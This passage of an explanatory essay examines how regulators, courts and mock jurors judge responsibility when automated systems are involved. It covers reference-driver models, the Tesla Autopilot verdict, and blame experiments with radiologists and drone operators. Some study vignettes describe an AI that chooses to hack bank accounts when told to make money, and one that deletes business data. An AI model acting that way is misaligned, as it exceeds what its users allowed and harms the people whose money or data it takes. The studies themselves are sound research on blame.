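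A driver model that brakes too early can set an unfair standard for the manufacturer. Olleja and colleagues imagine a car that drifts slightly, stays in its lane for a second or two and then cuts in sharply. The second model slows down at the first drift, so it has room to spare when the car cuts in. A careful human driver might reasonably ignore the drift and then be unable to avoid the crash, so the automated car would have to outperform that driver to pass the test.

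Both models assume a driver who is already watching the road, so neither is suitable for judging someone who has just received a takeover request. On the earlier estimates, a driver holding a device takes a median of 2.4 seconds to respond to an urgent request. With that figure in place of the first model's 1.15 seconds, she needs about 34 metres instead of 21. A court that used the regulation's figures to assess her would hold her to a standard designed for a driver who was already paying attention.

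### Attention and surprise

Other researchers have tried to derive the delay from how people perceive and decide, instead of fixing it in advance. In 2024 Engström and colleagues at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, published NIEON, a model of a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. As Olleja and colleagues explain, it represents a driver who expects others to behave in certain ways, and who responds after an event breaches those expectations and changes the driver's beliefs. Its developers designed it to explain response times in real traffic conflicts, which are closer to the 38 near-crashes than everyday motorway driving.

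NIEON sets a standard of attention by assuming that the driver is sober and looking at the danger, but attention is only part of careful driving. A driver can watch the road attentively and still follow the car in front too closely, and a model of her response to an emergency will not show that she should have left more room.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the driver's behaviour, including the choice between braking and steering. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep their experience close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects to make progress in her lane without hitting anything. When another car threatens that, the simulated driver looks for a plan that would make events match her expectations again.

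The model driver has several human limits. It judges distance and speed from how large the other vehicle looks and how fast that image grows, so it can miss a small change far away. It predicts a range of paths for the other vehicle but assumes, until it sees evidence otherwise, that people follow the rules of the road. It makes a new plan only when its accumulated surprise reaches a threshold. It can compare only a limited number of plans, and it needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between pedals.

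In one simulation, the car ahead brakes hard. The simulated driver perceives this after 0.6 seconds, accumulates enough surprise to change its plan after another 0.6, and starts to slow 0.2 seconds later, for a total of 1.4 seconds. In a second simulation, with higher speeds and a shorter gap, it perceives the braking in about 0.2 seconds. The delay therefore depends on the situation, as it should have in the three crashes of Regulation 157's first model.

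Schumann and colleagues tested their model in three kinds of emergency:

| Emergency | Human data | Were the settings adjusted to fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | A meta-analysis of braking times, and braking strength from drivers in the US and Africa | Yes |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | A British simulator study, with 21 or 22 responses for each of three paths | Yes |
| Car turns into the lane at a junction | A Canadian simulator study, with 26 first responses for each of two versions | No |

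The junction is the most persuasive test because the researchers did not adjust the model to match it. The median response times of the model and the human drivers were generally no more than 0.2 seconds apart. Both avoided most collisions when the other car started from a standstill but often crashed when it was already moving. The model matched people less well elsewhere. For example, when an oncoming car came only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues used a single set of parameters, so their simulated drivers varied less than real ones. None of the three emergencies is a motorway cut-in, so the results do not show how the model would have handled the 38 near-crashes.

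The model is most instructive where it fails in the same way as people. When the oncoming car headed straight for them at a shallow angle, most human drivers crashed, and so did the model in 82% of runs. Allowing the model to consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%. Removing its uncertainty about the other car's path eliminated the crashes, because it swerved early in a direction that turned out to be safe. But the other car might have returned to its own lane, and then the same swerve could have caused a collision. Judging drivers against a model without that uncertainty would repeat the mistake of judging the crew of Flight 1549 against pilots who knew what was about to happen.

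A model that predicts what most drivers do is not automatically a standard of care. If a regulator used this one unchanged, the shallow-angle collision would usually count as unpreventable, because typical drivers crash in it. To turn the model into a benchmark driver, someone would have to decide which of its limits to keep. Even a careful driver needs time to move her foot and cannot know what an oncoming driver will do. Deciding how many plans she should be able to compare in a second is harder, because the data can be used to measure how much that limit matters but not to settle how much of it to excuse.

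### A comparator without a fixed formula

The newer and broader Regulation 185 keeps the competent and careful human driver as the general standard, but leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it.

Britain proposed in May 2026 that the accompanying guidance should recognise different ways of doing this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer might compare its system with a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or show that the car behaves as a careful driver would. A later draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls the standard a technology-neutral comparator. It allows manufacturers to combine methods and treats none as better than the others. Manufacturers must account for national differences, and choose and interpret any data about human drivers appropriately.

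The guidance was still a draft when the UN's vehicle forum met in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the target for adoption was March 2027.

The evidence gives regulators good reason not to favour one model. The median response times of the two models in Regulation 157 differ by more than a second, even though the regulation presents both as examples of the same careful driver. But a free choice lets a manufacturer pick the model that suits its car. One company could claim that the crash at 18 metres was unpreventable, while another, using a quicker model, would have to admit that its car should have avoided it.

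Approval authorities could limit this by asking for results under several model drivers and requiring each model to pass a test like that of Olleja and colleagues before its results count. Regulation 185 already requires virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. A simulation that reproduces a car's brakes perfectly can still produce a wrong result if its model driver reacts half a second late.

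### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain has so far described careful driving in words. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Ministers would use them to decide whether a car can drive itself safely enough to be authorised. Self-driving cars should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
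3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their designed limits
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The two model drivers seem to fall short of the third and fifth principles. The first responds too late to count as proactive, and the second may brake too readily to be predictable. But the principles call only for "timely and contextually appropriate action". They do not specify when a car should brake for another that is drifting towards its lane, so an assessor would have to decide.

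Driving examiners already make such decisions about people, and British driving and vehicle agencies have adapted their framework so that assessors can apply it to automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition for lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That would set the standard well above the typical motorist, but it would still be a standard for whole journeys, and an examiner may never see a candidate deal with a violent cut-in.

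The tenth principle would affect anyone who uses a model driver in Britain. It requires comparisons with people to use data from similar places and circumstances, and to sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The 38 near-crashes meet only part of this requirement, because Chau and Liu excluded cases involving distraction but the drivers were on American roads.

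The Department also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because early fleets will be too small to provide enough data, and because crash rates vary between types of road. If careful drivers had one serious crash every ten million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. Ministers have to authorise a car before it has driven anything like that distance in Britain.

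The consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles driven in the United States without a human driver, which reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers. This is strong evidence about the fleet as a whole, but the Department treats it as a comparison with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A fleet could do much better than that average and still handle one kind of cut-in worse than a careful driver would.

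Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a standard higher than "careful and competent". The Department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that it could measure, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay the technology and its benefits. The first reason is weak because the Department has not defined "careful and competent" in measurable terms either.

The Department commissioned a study by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, *public perceptions on safety automated vehicles*, to find out what the public thought of the phrase. They held six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, though many found it ambiguous, and they accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than an average driver's. Participants described careful driving by what a person does, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed,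 and rarely by crash statistics. One participant suggested using the advanced driving exam, and others liked the idea.

Six workshops cannot measure national opinion. The confusion still matters because the phrase is also the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Someone who takes it to mean "average" would excuse a driver for a mistake that most people make, while someone who thinks of the advanced exam might blame her for it.

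## How jurors, observers and operators divide responsibility

Jurors can have different ideas of careful driving, and they sometimes have to agree on each party's percentage of responsibility. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash that involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car passed flashing lights and a stop sign, crossed a T-junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who had stopped there with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, and left him with broken bones and a brain injury. According to Michigan Public's *A jury orders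 Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025), McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much" and had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

McGee still had a duty to watch the road while using Autopilot, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He therefore had both the duty and the capacity to prevent the crash, and even the plaintiffs' lawyer called him negligent. The two sides disagreed about whether Tesla shared the responsibility.

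The plaintiffs, Benavides's family and Angulo, argued that the car should have had three more safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists them as a geofence to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" led people to rely on the system too much.

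In a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he had not read the company's warnings. Tesla also said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

If pressing the accelerator overrides the car's braking, the car is not an independent backup, and better hazard detection might not have saved Benavides. A geofence, by contrast, would have made Autopilot unavailable on that road, and McGee might then have kept looking ahead when the phone fell. Tesla objected that the plaintiffs' experts could only speculate about this. They could not have settled it by testing the car, since it depends on what McGee would have done.

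The argument about the name concerns McGee's beliefs. If we judge him by his own belief that the car would brake, he bears little blame for relying on it as a backup. Tesla wanted the jury to judge him by what he would have learned from the warnings. The plaintiffs replied, in effect, that Tesla had helped create his false belief.

Tesla's lawyer also pointed out that McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing, and concluded that the dropped phone was the only cause of the crash. Those trips are good evidence that McGee could get through safely when he was watching, but they barely test the design, because a backup makes a difference only when the driver fails.

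The Chamber of Commerce argued that the three features were not customary in 2019. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, custom does not settle the matter, and the Florida statute the brief cites refers to the technical knowledge of the time. Tesla added that the plaintiffs' experts had not named a comparable 2019 car with all three features, but one feature might have been enough. The Chamber's better argument is that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. This is a good reason for caution about automatic braking, but it does not apply to a geofence.

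### From a percentage to a payment

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed compensation for its share:

0.33 × $129 million = about $43 million.

Insurance Journal gives the two parts as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's 67% is about $86 million, but the judgment does not order him to pay it because he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Under full joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have claimed the whole loss from Tesla.

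Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that if McGee had been the one injured, his 67% share of the fault would have prevented him from recovering anything in most states. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, so the verdict is a weak guide to what their families could expect to recover.

The two percentages also measure different things. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, notes that the plaintiffs relied entirely on strict liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if the company was not careless. McGee's 67% reflects his negligence, but the jury did not have to find Tesla negligent to assign it the other 33%.

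### Punitive damages and the appeal

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to $243 million. These damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, so the jury did not calculate them from the 33%. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages, and its courts compare such negligence to criminal manslaughter. A company with a small share of the responsibility could therefore owe punitive damages if it knowingly put lives at risk, while one that was mostly responsible because of an honest design mistake could owe none.

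Tesla's share of responsibility may still limit the punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes, which would be about $128 million and reduce its total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs said that a pre-trial agreement based the cap on the total compensation of $129 million, and three times that is well above the $200 million in punitive damages. On Tesla's reading, the jury would have had to find the company about 52% responsible for the full $200 million to stand. A small change in its share would then alter both the compensation it owes and the cap on punitive damages.

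Tesla challenged the verdict in a motion to Judge Beth Bloom. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that the car was not defective, and that the jury should not have heard about other accidents, Elon Musk's public statements or missing crash data. In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida. The company also maintains that the punitive damages are unlawful because Autopilot met industry standards.

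According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data that the company had said did not exist. Tesla says it made an honest mistake about the data. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July 2026 asking the appeal court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punishment. The case was still pending at that point.

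### What such judgements can test

A verdict can test whether a model predicts what jurors will do. Shapley division, for example, gives the driver and the machine half the responsibility each if either could have prevented the crash. If either could have prevented the crash in Key Largo, the formula did not predict the jury's decision. The formula's division could still be fairer than the jury's, and even a perfect match would not prove that either was right.

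One trial is weak evidence even for predicting how jurors will divide responsibility. The jurors heard about the driver, the design, the advertising and the missing data together, so nobody can tell how much each affected the verdict. Cases that reach a jury are also unusual. Condon (2025), in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, reports that many similar claims had ended in dismissal or settlement, and that Tesla had refused to settle this one for $60 million. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla at all.

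To test whether people care about capacity, experimenters could describe the motorway crash to two groups, changing only the warning time, from four seconds in one version to twelve in the other. If both groups blamed the driver equally, we would know that people ignore the time available, but not whether they are right to do so. The experiments below vary other facts, so most of them test capacity only indirectly.

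### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) studied how people blame drivers and automated cars. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In the most important cases, the main driver headed towards a pedestrian, the backup failed to swerve, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100, and the first three experiments combined ratings of blame and causation.

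| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 17 |
| 2. Short descriptions, with ordinary and fully automated cars for comparison | 382 | 17 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 4 |
| 4. Realistic news articles | 375 | 11 |
| 5. Realistic news articles, with a sample representative of the US population | 2,000 | 3 |

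People blamed the human more in all five surveys, but the gap was smallest in the most representative sample. The first two surveys were also carried out in 2017, when few people had used such cars. Awad and Levine predicted that juries would tend to absolve manufacturers when driver and car both made mistakes, and recommended federal safety rules instead of relying on the courts. The Miami jury gave the driver the larger share of responsibility but also held Tesla responsible.

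The results give little sign that people make allowances for a supervisor's limited capacity. In four of the five experiments, whether a party was the main driver or the backup made less than two points' difference. Real supervisors often have less time to respond and may not have been following events closely, but the stories did not give participants the timings they needed to account for this.

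How much participants blamed the machine did depend on who else was involved. In the second experiment, they gave it 76 points when it drove alone and 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it, although it made the same error in both cases. The drop resembles splitting a fixed total of blame, even though participants rated each party separately and could have given both 100.

### Instructions, choice and extra parties

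*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five online experiments, with 50 people in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to hack bank accounts. The researchers varied how much the user specified. In some versions, an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table gives the average blame, out of 100, for whoever did the hacking.

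| Who did the hacking | Told only to make money | Told to hack the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 74 | 47 |
| Human | 94 | 87 |

An explicit instruction reduced the AI's blame by 26 points but the human's by only 7. A sensible explanation is that a person can refuse an order to commit a crime, while participants may have doubted that an AI could. If so, they assigned blame according to capacity, or at least according to what they believed the AI could do.

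They distinguished less between users. In one version the AI chose both the goal of gaining power and the means of achieving it, yet they gave the user 49 points of blame, almost the same as the 50 they gave a user who had asked the AI to make money. A user who supplied neither the goal nor the means has a better excuse, but the ratings did not reflect this.

The user's blame also fell when the story described the AI in more detail. It went from 50 to 28 when the story divided the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, although the user had given the same instruction and had no less control over what followed. The two groups were recruited for different experiments and had average ages of about 38 and 45, so differences between the people may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a lawyer could make an operator look less responsible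 just by describing the system as several components.

### When nobody can blame the machine

Jurors in a real trial cannot assign part of the fault to the software, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with the blame they would otherwise have given to an AI system. In the study, 199 Americans acting as mock jurors each judged two of four stories about accidental harm, such as a leaked manuscript or an AI that deleted business data. They first divided the fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after being told that the AI could not bear any fault.

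About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one story. One juror gave 65% of the fault to the program that had deleted the data and saw no separate fault in the company behind it, reasoning that the company was not directly involved.

Three jurors who began with identical answers to the manuscript story show what could happen next:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
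| Second answer, first juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company. The second kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions, and the third shifted fault from both the AI and the company to the victim and the user. In a state that simply deducts the victim's share of fault from damages, the third juror's change would have reduced the award for a $100,000 loss by $15,000.

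Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. Against a baseline that gives all of the AI's fault to the company, 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI showed leakage. This figure includes people like the second juror, who may only have been making the numbers add up to 100. Against a baseline that keeps the other parties' shares in the same proportions, 27% of 95 answers showed leakage, which is better evidence of a change in judgement. In 16 of those 95 answers, the user received extra fault despite having no more time, knowledge or control than before, which resembles a moral crumple zone.

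The AI's share of responsibility may not always belong to the company. Nguyen and colleagues compare the AI to an employee, whose employer answers for their mistakes, and to a manufacturer's product. Both comparisons support holding the company responsible, but neither helps much if a juror blamed the AI for something the user should have caught. An investigator would need to ask why the juror blamed the AI.

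The same experiment contains the most direct test of whether jurors consider capacity. Before dividing the fault, jurors answered yes or no to whether each party had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and had the capacity to do so. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the parties who had caused harm unintentionally, placing those with both an obligation and the capacity highest, those with only one next and those with neither lowest. The higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if the shares of fault were shuffled at random.

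This supports models that combine role duties with capacity, but only for ranking the parties. When a juror answered all the questions the same way for two parties, the shares of responsibility the juror gave them were within ten points in only 37% of cases, compared with 27% by chance. Much of this variation may arise because yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish a driver who had three seconds from one who had twenty. The answers also record what jurors thought a party could do, so a juror who wrongly believes that any driver can brake within a second will answer consistently but from a false estimate.

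Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust the percentages to get the payment they want. After the second round, some jurors learned about rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to the payment, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is at least half at fault. An on-screen calculator converted their percentages into dollars. Few jurors moved a party across such a threshold, and those who did gave reasons other than the payment. Jurors would find it harder to ignore the money with an injured person like Angulo in the courtroom.

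### Radiologists who miss what software finds

In medicine, what the machine found can change how jurors see a doctor's mistake. Researchers asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest that turned out to be cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the percentage who sided with the patient:

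| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 64% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50% | 65% |
| It also missed it, and jurors saw how often it misses one | 34% | 56% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were much more likely to find against a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed if the AI had flagged it. Some of this increase is justified, because a flag gives the doctor information and a chance to look again. But jurors also know that this flag was right, which invites hindsight bias. If nine out of ten flags are false alarms, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them and occasionally dismiss a correct one.

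Information about error rates helps jurors see the decision as the doctor saw it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this information also made jurors less severe when the AI had flagged the abnormality. The third row of the table concerns the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it passes as clear that contain an abnormality. When that rate is low, a miss by the AI suggests that the scan was unusually difficult. The software then works a little like the colleague in Reason's substitution test. It is an imperfect substitute, since a person may easily see something that software misses, or the reverse may happen.

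When jurors were not told the AI's error rate, its failure did not reliably protect the radiologist. The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Jurors seem to have counted a correct AI against the radiologist, and to have counted a mistaken one in the radiologist's favour only when they knew its error rate. A hospital that keeps records of its AI's errors could therefore help its doctors in court.

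Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding on a brain scan flagged by AI. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care after examining the scan once, with the AI's result already available. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist had examined it both before and after seeing the result.

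The second radiologist took more care, so judging that doctor less harshly is reasonable. An independent first look might also catch abnormalities that the software misses. But the experiment measured jurors' opinions, so it cannot show that two readings prevent more mistakes than one. If a hospital adds a ten-second first look mainly to influence jurors, its patients may benefit very little.

All these jurors read short summaries, and none had to agree on a verdict with eleven other people, so the percentages are a better guide to which facts matter than to how often doctors would lose real cases. Still, a radiologist who expects such verdicts has a reason to report every flag, and some patients would then have unnecessary tests. The operator in the dairy control room could not avoid blame by questioning an alert instead of obeying it, and a radiologist who reports every flag may also be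 blamed if a patient complains about the tests.

### How overseers judge themselves

In a drone experiment, Faas and colleagues asked operators about their own responsibility. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather or a broken camera. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the decision support left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

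In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience one. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People who had only one available action felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. Ratings of the system's responsibility differed between the groups with one and six actions, although the paper's summary describes them as unchanged.

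None of the four groups could have prevented the last crash. Their feelings of responsibility differed because some groups had appeared to have a choice. Someone with several plausible options could reasonably think that the decision mattered, so this difference fits a measure of blame based on what people believed beforehand, but not one based on what they could actually have done.

The group with one action also made the best and fastest decisions. Removing some of the wrong options did not significantly improve accuracy if at least two actions remained. Faas and colleagues see a conflict between safety and responsibility, because the only restriction that clearly improved performance also took away people's choice. The conflict depends on how good the decision support is. In the first nine rounds its recommendation was always correct, so a person with one option could not improve on it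 but could still make a mistake. With less reliable support, people might need the other options to correct it.

Participants in that group could still reject the only action on offer, and they did so in about 3% of their decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so they had the authority to refuse but no way to achieve a better outcome.
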